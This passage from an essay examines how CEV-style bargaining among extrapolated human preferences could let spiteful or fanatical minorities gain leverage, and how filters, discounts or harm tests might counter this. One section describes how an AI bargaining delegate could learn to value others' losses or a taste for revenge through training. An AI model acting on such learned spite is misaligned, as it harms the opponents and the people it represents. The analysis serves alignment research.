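Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that the problem is a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* distinguishes its voting rule from a random dictatorship because its delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. But in Cederborg's example, the bargaining itself leads nearly everyone to vote for a punishment.

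### Objections to the thought experiment

Some readers objected that people's preferences have limits, so no outcome can be worse than a certain floor. If the lesser punishment is already close to that floor, the heretics have no reason to accept it just to avoid a slightly worse one. On this view, the thought experiment resembles *Pascal's mugging*, an argument in which a tiny chance of enormous stakes outweighs everything else.

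Cederborg replies that a chance of one in 100, or even one in 1,000, isn't tiny in that sense. He also doubts that the two punishments would be similarly bad, because the lesser one uses only horrors that the heretic can understand, while the maximum one uses everything that a superhuman mind can invent. He is guessing how people would value extreme outcomes, but the argument also works with less extreme ones. In Yudkowsky's version, with 1% of people spiteful, the majority's baseline falls below zero once the worst outcome is more than 99 times as bad as the best one is good. A floor on utility protects the majority only if it stops the worst outcome from counting as that bad.

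Another objection is that true fanatics are rare. This limits the damage in absolute terms. If one person in a million is spiteful and *k* is 100, they can demand about 0.01% of the future. But that is still 101 times their proportional share, and if *k* were a million they could again demand everything. Cederborg replies that the rule gives the largest bonus to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever the population is like. Whether anyone would still want to hurt others after reflection is a separate question.

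The skew itself might also shrink. One critic suggested that evolved creatures can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, and that future minds designed for happiness might not have this imbalance. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best was good, *k* would be 1 and the bonus would be far smaller, though each spiteful person could still demand as much as two others.

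A more practical objection is that governments with powerful armies would be unlikely to submit to a parliament of delegates. They will compare any proposal with what they could get by acting alone, and a strong party might prefer to crush its opponents and bargain with whoever is left. Cederborg largely agrees that nobody will now adopt this version of CEV. He is worried because the flaw went unnoticed for years, and another proposal with a hidden flaw might be put into practice before anyone finds it.

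Cederborg also argues much more broadly that any AI that does what a large group wants is extremely dangerous to each member, because no individual has meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. His remedy would give people such influence. The thought experiment supports a narrower claim, since it depends on delegates who believe in a random draw, and other disagreement points give different results.

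### Letting each party control only its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a baseline modelled on a market, for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory controls a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability, and can either make deals with the other theories or spend its share alone. They contrast this with three baselines from earlier work: a random dictator, the worst possible outcome by each theory's own standards (an "anti-utopia"), and whatever would happen if the person did nothing.

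In the example with 100 people, an own-share baseline would give each person 1% of the resources. If nobody can use their share to affect anyone else, the other 99 together achieve 0.99 without a deal, and the spiteful person spends his 1% on his own projects. A future worth nothing is then no longer an improvement for the majority, who would refuse anything below 0.99. His spite therefore gains him nothing beyond his 1%.

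| What happens if talks fail | Each of the 99 expects | The spiteful person expects | His share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw picks who decides everything | −0.01 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Everyone gets the worst outcome by their own standards | −100 | 0 | 100% |
| Each controls 1% and can use it against others | −0.01 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Each controls 1% and cannot reach others | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

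The anti-utopia baseline favors him most. The 99 start from −100, so escaping torment alone counts as a gain of 100, and a good future would raise that gain only to 101. The product of gains, which the Nash solution maximizes, is therefore largest when he gets everything.

Dividing the resources protects the majority only if the spiteful person can't use his share to hurt them. If he can use his 1% this way, he does 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of harm, and their baseline is back at −0.01.

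Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a milder case in which separate shares work against each other, much like Ord's rival gifts for gun rights and gun control. Jane wants to give away her savings but is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is wrong. If each theory controls half the money, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception. Giving everything to a malaria charity is better on both theories, and the Nash solution selects it. Money spent against either theory does no more harm by that theory's standards than the same money could do good, so the conflict only wastes Jane's savings. With negative skew, the same kind of interference would leave one side far worse off than if nobody had spent anything.

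A baseline in which nobody can reach anyone else rests on three large assumptions. One is that someone has already settled who is entitled to what, because the shares exist before the bargaining begins. The table gives everybody an equal share, which someone who now owns a great deal might dispute.

This baseline also assumes a power strong enough to stop every attack. Real governments might go to war if talks failed, so a designer who chooses this baseline is setting a fair starting point, not predicting what would happen. Parties who expected to win the war would have to agree, or be forced, to accept less than they could get without a deal.

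The remaining assumption is that nobody cares what happens inside another person's share. Cederborg's lesser punishment is to torment newly created minds. A fanatic could do this within his own 1%, without harming any heretics. If the others cared about those minds as much as about their own lives, their baseline would return to −0.01.

### One punisher among billions

Another repair keeps the random draw but lets the winner choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligent AI. Hurting heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no winner could choose it. Cederborg accepts that this limit rules out the punishment but argues that it could rule out every other option as well.

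He imagines Bob, who believes that an AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so. Bob would rather have no such AI than let one he considers unethical for sparing heretics decide the fate of the world, and no amount of land or wealth would change his mind. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be with no AI. If it doesn't, the outcome is worse than having no AI by Bob's standards. So no option is a Pareto improvement over having no AI, whatever the other billions of people want.

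Cederborg thinks that Bob's view combines ordinary moral attitudes. People condemn a witness who could safely report a serious crime but doesn't. Many believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and many care who holds power as well as what they do with it. Cederborg's argument requires only one person who combines these attitudes and holds them absolutely. Two such people could do even more damage if they disagreed about who the heretics were. If everyone was a heretic to at least one of them, nothing that made anybody's life better would count as a Pareto improvement.

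One critic answered with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and a machine can make 20 more. The fanatic's score is the number of cakes he has, plus the amount of torture the heretics suffer, minus the number of cakes they have. If he gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, his score rises by 11 − 9 = 2 and every heretic is better off. Fanatics and heretics do trade in the real world, so a large enough gain for themselves usually seems to outweigh their hostility.

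The example works for the same reason as the division of the field, where an envious Tomas would accept some share however large *b* was. Cederborg replies that most fanatics may well accept some compromise, but that a single person who accepts none is enough to rule out every improvement. The critic put the chance that people like Bob would block every improvement at about 20%, but stressed that the figure was unstable. One way around Bob might be to build an AI that is unable to punish anyone and so has no duty to. Another might be to build many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which decides the fate of the world. Cederborg answers that Bob would regard building them as another way of letting heretics go unpunished. A cleverer AI wouldn't help either, because if one person demands something that another refuses, it could only confirm that no solution exists.

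The claim is logically sound if the bargain includes someone like Bob, requires unanimity, and has a baseline that Bob prefers to every AI that spares heretics. The result is much less terrible than the parliament's. If no Pareto improvement exists, the bargain fails and the world goes on without the AI, with whatever dangers that involves, but nobody has to accept a punishment.

Leaving out the people who can't be satisfied would make a deal possible again. Cederborg warns that the outcome would then depend mostly on people who can only just be satisfied. Their advantage could be very large. When the field is divided with *b* = 99, for example, Tomas would receive 99.5% of it.

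## How common is spite, and would it survive reflection?

How much a designer should worry about hostile minorities depends on how many people want to hurt others for its own sake, and whether they would still want to after reflection. Economists have tried to measure such hostility by letting people destroy a stranger's money without gaining anything themselves. Many do, but often out of envy, resentment or fear. When researchers remove most of those motives, the share who still destroy money ranges from zero to about 15%.

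### Burning other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people in groups of four. Everyone built up money over ten rounds of betting, but the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet got higher stakes and an extra gift. They entered the final stage with about £11 on average, against about £6 for the other two. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' winnings, at a price of between 2 and 25 pence per pound destroyed. Nobody could make money this way, yet 62.5% of players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Raising the price from 2 to 10 pence made little difference.

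The share was almost the same among players who clearly understood the instructions, so confusion doesn't explain the result. Spite doesn't explain it well either. Players without gifts cared about whether others had deserved their money. Players with gifts concentrated more on money that others had won by betting, apparently because they expected to lose their own anyway. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) uses a similar design to study resentment. Its participants could spend up to 40 pence to cut the bonuses of people who had looked up their answers with a language model.

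In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, the experimenter carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. Players had no reason to retaliate in advance, because their choices counted only if nobody else's did. Almost half still burned money, but most of them seemed to want a more equal ranking, so envy and a sense of fairness remained possible motives.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) removed the inequality in *The pleasure of being nasty*. In their "joy-of-destruction" game, two players receive endowments that are equal on average, and each decides how much of the other's to destroy. The destruction rate was 8.5% when victims could see what had happened. It rose to almost 40% when chance might also destroy the money, so that victims couldn't tell who was responsible.

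That game had several rounds and destruction was free. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann 2009) used a single round and charged players for the damage they did. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago 2026), 25.8% of players destroyed money when the loss could be blamed on chance, and 10% did when it couldn't. Many in the first group were afraid, since 56.3% of them expected their partner to do the same to them. The rest of that group, about 11% of all players, paid to hurt a partner they didn't expect to hurt them. When the loss couldn't be blamed on chance, only about 1% of players did so.

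A more direct way to remove fear is to let only one of the two players destroy anything. Jeon and Mago review four such experiments, by Abbink and de Haan, Simunovic and colleagues, Kessler and colleagues, and Chowdhury and colleagues. The first two also tested a version in which both players could destroy.

| Experiment | Both players can strike | Only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 77.8% | 0% |
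| Simunovic and colleagues | About half | 4% |
| Kessler and colleagues | Not compared | 15.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Not compared | 11% |

Fear accounts for most of the destruction in the first two experiments. The other two suggest that a minority of people will hurt a stranger who poses no threat, although doing so cost them nothing in Chowdhury's version.

Some of this minority may only be reacting to an odd situation. People in a laboratory with only one available action may take it because they are bored. Müller and colleagues found less destruction when participants had something else to do, and almost none when the instructions described the money as common property. In a study of 480 people in rural Namibia, 29.8% destroyed money under ordinary anonymity, but only 15.8% did when they had to tell the experimenter what they had chosen. When their choices were completely hidden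 from the experimenter, 19.4% destroyed money, so the added secrecy did not raise the rate.

These differences make the best-known average hard to interpret. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries and found that people destroyed others' money in about 30% of the cases where they could. The rate varied from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games designed to produce feuds. The average includes any destruction that brings no financial gain, whether the motive is spite, envy, status or revenge. The paper found no sign that journals favour studies with high rates. Field experiments produced more destruction than laboratory ones.

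Karakostas and colleagues left out auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Someone who expects to lose can bid more than the item is worth to them just to make the winner pay more. But people also overbid because they misunderstand the rules or enjoy winning, and the researchers found no reliable way to separate these motives from spite.

Estimates from other methods differ widely. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, ran joy-of-destruction tasks with more than 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults. About 4% acted destructively when deciding alone, and about 13% as part of a group. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which estimates people's values from their choices, reports that a third of them gave negative weight to another person's payoff and 11% gave negative weight to their own. Few people want to be poorer, so errors in the estimates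 might account for some of both figures.

### Spite towards anyone, wrongdoers or outsiders

Most of these experiments hide who the victim is, so they mainly detect a wish to hurt people in general. That may be the rarest kind of spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report from a research group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, distinguishes three kinds:

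- *Generalized spite* is a wish to frustrate other people's preferences, whoever they are. A wish to impose large costs on others unconditionally is rare in humans.
- *Vengeful or retributive spite* is a wish to hurt people who have wronged you or broken a norm. A taste for punishing wrongdoers exists everywhere.
- *Group-specific spite* is a wish to hurt members of a particular group. It is more common than generalized spite and has probably contributed to many genocides.

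Punishing people to deter them isn't spiteful, because the punisher would skip the punishment if it didn't deter anyone. But psychologists have found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Cederborg's Bob, who would rather have no powerful AI than one that spares heretics, is an extreme example of someone who wants retribution.

Experiments suggest that hostility between groups needs a real social division. Simunovic and colleagues assigned people to groups arbitrarily and found that they were no more hostile to the other group than to their own. But in eastern Slovakia, adolescents who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers were peaceful, this discrimination almost disappeared.

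### How an AI delegate might become spiteful

An AI that bargains for someone could be more spiteful than the person it represents. Suppose developers train Tomas's delegate in thousands of practice negotiations and keep the versions that beat their opponents by the widest margin. Making Miriam lose a hectare then increases the delegate's margin as much as winning one for Tomas. The delegate may learn to value her loss for its own sake and bargain like the envious Tomas with *b* = 1, even if the real Tomas cares only about his own land.

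The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three other ways this could happen. An agent with a real taste for revenge may get better deals because others are afraid to provoke it, so training may favour that taste. A system that imitates people may learn from those who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. A habit of punishing cheats might spread to situations where punishment serves no purpose.

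Developers often train language models on ratings from human judges. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus, a researcher on long-term risks, worries that cruel judges might reward cruel answers. He suggests screening judges for traits such as sadism but doubts that this would matter much, because such traits are relatively rare, judges follow detailed instructions, and a model may behave very differently outside its training situations.

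Developers could also score agents on what they achieve instead of on how far they beat others, and remove vengeful examples from the training data. But a delegate sometimes has to punish bad behaviour to avoid being exploited, so developers need tests that distinguish an agent that punishes for a good reason from one that enjoys punishing. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that such measures would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong in other ways.

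### Hostility that reflection might remove

The optimistic view is that most hostility rests on a mistake or on a feeling that people would rather not have, like Fred's hatred of Steve or the bitterness of the campaigner against green shoes. The experiments give this view some support. Fear of being attacked rests on a belief that better information would often correct. In Simunovic's game, most players who had chosen to strike first switched to defending themselves when they could.

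Information can also soften a wish to punish. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Japan let people pay to reduce donations to businesses that had ignored the government's request to close. Participants were willing to pay, but this willingness disappeared when they learned that a business was following safety rules or might go bankrupt.

Other causes of spite are hard to defend as reasons for it. Extreme heat makes people more destructive. In another experiment, 22% of participants destroyed money under normal conditions, but nobody did after hugging before the game. Few people would stand by a wish to hurt a stranger if they knew it depended on the temperature of the room. Having to justify a choice to others also reduces spite, since Bauer et al. found much less destruction when groups had to discuss their decision.

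But more knowledge doesn't always make people kinder. Chowdhury and colleagues showed some participants the political affiliation of the person whose money they could destroy, and this increased destruction among both Democrats and Republicans. An idealized Miriam would know everybody's politics and every cruel thing they had done. She would also know why they had done it, which might make her more forgiving, but the experiment did not test that.

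### Motives that might resist reflection

Althaus thinks two motives could survive reflection. The first is malevolence, by which he means traits such as sadism and psychopathy. Some people with cruel urges would gladly lose them, as Fred would, but others approve of their urges and see empathy as a weakness. The second is ideological fanaticism. Fanatics typically forbid doubt and treat anyone who disagrees as evil.

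*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and co-authors, applies this to CEV. Extrapolation is supposed to bring people closer to who they wish they were, but a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less willing to compromise. In the essay's example, a theocratic ruler in 2040 has had thousands of people tortured and executed. If he learned that his beliefs were false, he would learn that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, so he might prefer an AI that made the world fit his beliefs.

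Whether he keeps his hostility then depends on who controls the reflection. If the procedure gives him true beliefs whether he wants them or not, any hatred that rests on a false doctrine should weaken, but he could fairly object that the result no longer represents him. If the procedure adds only knowledge he would agree to receive, it may stop almost at once. Many ordinary believers might also limit what they agree to learn. In the World Values Survey, 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science, and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts.

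Like Miriam's disapproval of the simulator, a belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer could survive even complete knowledge. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about support for extreme punishment, and analysed the 1,084 who met their quality criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% said that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. Religion alone doesn't explain the pattern, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

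These figures are weak evidence of what people would do. The samples came from online panels that do not represent whole countries, the questions were abstract, and translation may have changed their meaning. The quality checks removed almost two thirds of the respondents, which suggests many people answered carelessly. The three-part test helps because somebody clicking at random would rarely pass it. The test also measures something different from belief in hell. Christianity Today (2021) reported a survey in which 53% of Americans described hell as a place of psychological and physical suffering, but believing that God punishes sinners doesn't commit anybody to building a hell, and many believers would consider it blasphemous to build one.

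Another reason for doubt is that moral views help people win status. In a group that admires severity towards outsiders, members may sincerely come to value severity. People have committed many atrocities in the name of morality. One answer is that such views are partly a performance, and a person's real values are the ones that make the most sense of their behaviour as a whole. Those values usually include some concern for others, but it is often weak, and the wish for status may be just as real. Status is also a positional good, so a person who gave up every cruel belief could still want others to rank below them.

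Groups can make spite worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", in which members prove their loyalty by proposing ever harsher measures. CEV models people's influence on one another, so it could reproduce such a spiral or the opposite effect, as in Slovakia, where peaceful peers almost eliminated discrimination.

No current experiment can show which effect would be stronger, because nobody has observed an idealized preference. Zizzo and Oswald's sessions lasted about 45 minutes and involved a few pounds, whereas idealization might represent centuries of thought about the whole future. Researchers could get slightly closer by testing how firmly people hold hostile views. For example, an AI interviewer could spend several hours with people who consistently support eternal punishment, present the best arguments against it, and ask them again a month later.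 If most changed their minds, that would give the optimistic view some support, but if they didn't, a defender of CEV could still say they hadn't yet heard the right argument.

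## How could a procedure filter or discount these preferences, and what would that cost?

A designer who can't count on reflection to remove hostile or meddlesome wishes could build safeguards into the bargaining procedure itself. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists the preferences of evil people and the competition for positional goods among the open problems for a machine whose actions affect more than one person. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes alignment as a pipeline in which developers collect people's judgments, learn an objective from them, and then optimize an AI's behaviour for that objective. A bargain has similar stages, and a designer could intervene at four points. If Tomas envies Miriam while the AI divides the field between them, the options are:

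- *Removing preferences from the input.* The AI deletes Tomas's envy before it works out what he wants.
- *Lowering their weight.* The AI counts his envy at, say, a tenth of its strength.
- *Barring outcomes from the agenda.* The AI counts his envy in full but may not consider any division that leaves either neighbour with less than 40% of the field.
- *Checking the finished bargain.* Somebody may reject the division after the AI has worked it out.

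Harsanyi's exclusion of malice acts on the input, as do the filters that Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, defends.

Agenda rules don't require judging motives. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an AI model by its effects on people's welfare, compared with choosing at random between the available options. It then looks for the model that produces the highest total welfare while keeping harm to individuals or groups within a set bound. *Position* similarly treats honesty, accuracy and lawfulness as limits that an AI may not cross for any gain in usefulness.

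But a bound on harm doesn't distinguish between sources of harm. If Miriam's welfare falls by 10 whenever Tomas enters his simulator, a rule that nobody may lose more than 5 keeps him out. Agenda rules can also leave the parties nothing to agree on. With *b* = 4, Tomas would accept no less than 80% of the field, so guaranteeing Miriam 40% would leave it idle. Allowing only Pareto improvements has the same weakness, since one fanatic who accepts no compromise can block everything. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) would weigh an AI's side effects on other people against its benefits instead of reducing the side effects to zero, but then somebody has to set the weights.

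### Yudkowsky's three-stage check

Arbital describes checking the finished result and keeping a filter in reserve. This arrangement is meant for cases such as one where 90% of extrapolated humanity would keep artificial people as slaves and the people behind the AI project are horrified.

Letting the programmers inspect the result would be simpler, but they might override it for bad reasons. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV procedure, look at its output, and are horrified to find so few glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look, though, a technical error could destroy their world. One compromise is to let a single volunteer look and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that no other information gets out. The three-stage check gives the decision to idealized people instead:

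1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive as if nobody were going to check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI deletes that worry, so that the prospect of a veto can't influence what people want.
2. The AI extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and has them vote the result up or down. They can't amend it. The AI also removes any hope that rejecting it would lead to something they like better, so they judge only whether it is too horrible to allow. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
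3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but drops all decision processes that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody could fairly complain about the fallback. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands a place for the part of her that would act against everyone else if it had the power. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, the contributors may unilaterally leave that part out, and if it isn't, she has no reason to defend that part. Arbital calls this "poetic justice" and presents the fallback as the smallest sufficient filter. It defends the final shutdown by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

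The argument is persuasive against someone who cares about no one else, but many preferences in this bargain come from people who do care about others. If Miriam had unchecked power, she would ask Tomas what he wanted, worry about his welfare, and then take him out of the simulator for his own good. The fallback would probably keep her meddlesome preference.

The filter might also remove too much. Arbital discusses dropping both whole decision processes and "parts" of them. If Tomas cares about nothing except his simulator, dropping him would make him lose his say over his own house, whereas Harsanyi excluded malice but still counted even a sadist's need for food and shelter. Dropping only a motive removes less, but the AI then has to decide where one motive ends and another begins. The filter also depends on who counts as "other people". Slave owners who would respect every living human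 pass the test unless artificial people count too, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

The contributors' privilege is harder to defend. Their vote expresses an external preference, about how everyone else will live, and only their external preferences can stop the process. A result that was terrible for a region with no contributors would still pass if the contributors didn't mind. A defender could say that the veto is needed to get powerful people to cooperate. In his comment on Arbital, Christiano noted that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and suggested giving each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. This practical reason for the veto would favour the powerful whether or not they had contributed.

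A check for horror would also miss lesser abuses. In the earlier example with 100 people, one spiteful person won about 11% of the resources instead of 1%. The others would still have a good future with the remaining 89%, so idealized contributors would have little reason to reject the outcome as too horrible.

### What a full filter gives up

A filter can do harm even if it recognises every external preference correctly. Suppose Miriam and Tomas each own a galaxy. Using a galaxy privately is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the other person. Either owner could instead devote their galaxy to a shared good, which is worth 0.6 to each of them regardless of whose galaxy is used.

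Neither owner would switch their galaxy from private use alone, because the one who switched would drop from 1 to 0.6. If they switch together, each gets 0.6 from each galaxy, or 1.2 in total. But if the procedure ignores what each owner wants for the other's galaxy, each appears to be giving up 1 to get 0.6. The procedure therefore keeps both galaxies in private use, and each owner gets only 1. The same filter would block the much larger gains from moral public goods.

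Chang's exception for unanimous preferences would rescue this deal, but only if no third owner disliked the shared good.

A full filter would also leave little to count in some decisions that researchers already study. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their methods with people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses. People who answer a trolley problem aren't among the people at risk, so their answers are almost entirely about what should happen to others.

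### Why a uniform discount falls short

A discount would keep some of the gains from shared goods. It has to shrink a person's external preferences relative to their personal ones, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the overall scale of each person's utility.

If preferences about the other's galaxy count at weight *w*, switching together appears to be worth 0.6 + 0.6*w* to each owner, which is more than 1 only if *w* is above 2/3. The same discount must apply to Tomas's envy. With *b* = 0.5 and *w* = 2/3, the procedure divides the field as if *b* were 1/3, and he gets 62.5% of it.

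| Weight on external preferences | Apparent value of switching | Do the owners switch? | Tomas's share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Yes | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | Yes | 65.5% |
| 2/3 | 1 | No apparent gain | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | No | 60% |
| 0 | 0.6 | No | 50% |

By the time the discount has taken away a quarter of Tomas's advantage, it has already cost both owners their deal.

A discount works better in large groups. If *n* owners each value private use *r* times as much as the shared good, switching together appears worthwhile when

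*w* > (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

In the earlier thought experiment, a million galaxy owners valued simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as consensium. A weight of about one thousandth would preserve their deal. At a weight of 1%, they would still switch, and Tomas would get only 50.2% of the field. But in the example of 10 billion people who valued self-simulations 5 billion times as much, the weight would have to exceed one half. A designer would have to choose the weight without knowing these ratios.

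A low weight can also keep a spiteful person from gaining concessions. The spiteful person among the 100 scored tormenting the others at 10 and his own projects at 1. If his spite counted at less than a tenth of its strength, his delegate would choose his projects after winning the random draw, so the others would no longer have to offer him anything to prevent the torment. But if he scored tormenting them at 10,000, the weight would have to be below one ten-thousandth, and the million galaxy owners would lose their deal.

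Another approach, *variance normalization*, ignores the content of preferences. It rescales each person's scores so that they vary equally across all the options, then adds them up. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows how one person with unusual preferences could determine the outcome. Suppose there are 10²² possible designs for the next AI. Ordinary people consider half of them good and half bad, so their rescaled scores are +1 and −1. Bob wants exactly one design and considers all the others equally worthless. Rescaling puts his favourite about 10¹¹ points above the rest, which outweighs a loss of 2 points for each of 8 billion people.

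### Removing only hostile or unwelcome preferences

A more selective filter could do better than a uniform discount. The post *combining individual preference utility functions* compares two filters. The first removes all preferences about other people, which would also remove most preferences about social and cultural systems, including the wish that others have basic human rights. The second removes only "anti-altruistic" preferences, so it would ignore the wish that others suffer but still allow punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution. It would not allow punishment for the sake of abstract justice. The post suggests that most people might agree to the second filter, since they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

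In the two worked examples, this filter gets the best of both results. The galaxy owners switch and get 1.2 each, and an envious Tomas gets half the field. However, the filter would not remove Miriam's wish to end his life in the simulator, because she doesn't want him to suffer.

Cederborg proposes a filter based on consent in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a preference about a person only if it is concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of counting it. The heretics would refuse to have the fanatics' wishes counted, so their delegates would no longer need to accept a lesser punishment to avoid the maximum one. Miriam could likewise refuse to have Tomas's envy counted. The galaxy owners could approve of counting each other's preferences because both would gain.

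The exception for well-being creates a loophole. Miriam believes that leaving the simulator would be good for Tomas, so her preference that he leave counts without his approval unless the AI measures his well-being by his own standards. The rule also requires the AI to decide whom a preference is about. Tomas can block Miriam's wish to close the cramped sheds if it is about him, but not if it is about the animals.

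### Relabelled and mixed preferences

People could get around a filter by describing an external preference as a personal one. According to the post that proposes removing anti-altruistic preferences, it is tricky to separate wanting higher status for oneself from wanting lower status for others. The earlier formula for Tomas's envy fits either description. If he says he resents Miriam's land, the filter removes his resentment and he gets half the field. If he says he enjoys being ahead, the filter keeps this as a personal pleasure and he gets two thirds.

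Someone who morally disapproves of a neighbour's way of life can make the same move by saying "I suffer when they sin" and asking for relief from that suffering. In a footnote, Chang points out that any external preference becomes personal if the "goods" a person wants may include the satisfaction of external preferences. He suggests that Dworkin must have had a narrower meaning in mind, perhaps limited to a person's own sensory or physical experiences. But distress is an experience too, so the objector's preference for relief would still count as personal when the suffering is real.

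Chang also discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which most citizens despise a minority so much that just knowing it is there upsets them. Williams suggested that a utilitarian should ignore pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. An AI with a good enough model of Miriam might apply this test by working out whether the simulator would still upset her if she didn't disapprove of it. The test removes distress that comes from a rejected moral view but keeps distress from noise or bad smells. It also requires the designers to say which views they reject, which a bargain among rival moral views was supposed to avoid.

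A less judgmental test would offer Miriam a remedy that affects only her. The AI could make sure she never sees the simulator, or help her stop feeling upset about it. If her own suffering is the whole problem, she should accept. If she refuses because Tomas would still be inside, at least part of her preference is about him.

Many preferences are mixed. Someone may dislike public displays of pornography partly because they find them unpleasant and partly because they condemn the people who enjoy them. On Chang's reading, Dworkin would apparently allow such feelings to justify limits on public display, because nobody can separate the two parts. Kaplow and Shavell imagine an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but does so because she loves to please an audience. A planner who ignored that pleasure would have her stay at home. Chang's rule protects the singer, because her motive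 shapes her own life, but a parent's wish to raise a child in a religion concerns both the parent's life and the child's.

An AI that worked out idealized values directly wouldn't need to rely on what people said, but a system that uses people's reports can give them a reason to lie. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that any such method is equivalent to offering each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, then choosing that person's favourite item from it. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but using it as the baseline for bargaining gave spiteful people their leverage. Adding a filter can also bring back the incentive to lie, because two people who rank the outcomes identically may get different results if they give different reasons.

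### Who writes the filter?

If the designers write the filter, their own moral views decide which wishes count. *Position* accepts that its fixed requirements would rule out a great many preferences that people actually hold. It opposes negotiating such standards because people with objectionable values might write those values into the result. To avoid relying on popularity, it ties its requirements to external measures, such as judging an AI's accuracy by how well it forecasts events. No comparable measure shows whether Miriam's wish about the simulator is meddlesome. *Position* also discusses the objection that its requirements reflect a particular culture.

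A narrow filter is not neutral either. Some writers would exclude only preferences that deny other people's equal worth. Chang cites the objection that a person can sincerely believe that women and men have equal worth and still think it immoral for women to do certain jobs. The filter would allow that person's preference that women not do those jobs, although acting on it would restrict women's lives as much as acting on open contempt would.

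Korinek and Balwit suggest that an AI should follow the rankings on which society generally agrees, such as that saving lives is desirable, and that near-universal agreement could be enough. They expect larger groups to agree on less. A committed fanatic could block a filter that needed everyone's consent, because he wouldn't agree to have his own wishes removed. A filter that needed the consent of only 95% wouldn't protect a minority of 2% that everyone else despised. Halpern notes that the written principles some companies use to train AI themselves come from combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

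The parties might agree more easily before they know the results. Arbital compares CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same method for measuring it. Neither can predict whom the method will favour. Miriam, however, already knows that she disapproves of the simulator, so she can predict that a ban on meddlesome preferences would disadvantage her more than it would Tomas.

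## Can a harm test separate protecting others from meddling with them?

A filter that removes meddling but keeps protective concern needs a test to tell them apart. The best-known test is whether the conduct harms anyone besides the person doing it. This gives sensible results when people agree about what harm is, but many of the preferences that are hardest to handle in a bargain come from people who disagree about it.

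### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use legal force or the pressure of public opinion against a person only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason (quoted in Pomona College's course notes, *Mill's Harm Principle*, 2024). Under this principle, Miriam could not force Tomas out of his simulator for his own sake, however sure she was that it was ruining him.

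Mill knew that people can be deeply upset by how others live. He denied that this distress competes with a person's interest in how they live their own life, any more than a thief's desire for a purse competes with the owner's desire to keep it. A thief who wants the purse more than its owner does still has no claim to it. Mill's argument challenges any procedure that weighs preferences by strength alone.

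He also argued from reciprocity. Most Spaniards of his time considered any non-Catholic worship grossly impious, and Spanish law forbade it in public. Protestants who resented that law could not consistently ban whatever they found impious. The argument suits a bargain because it requires people to accept only a rule they want others to follow. It has no force against someone who thinks persecution is right when his own side does it.

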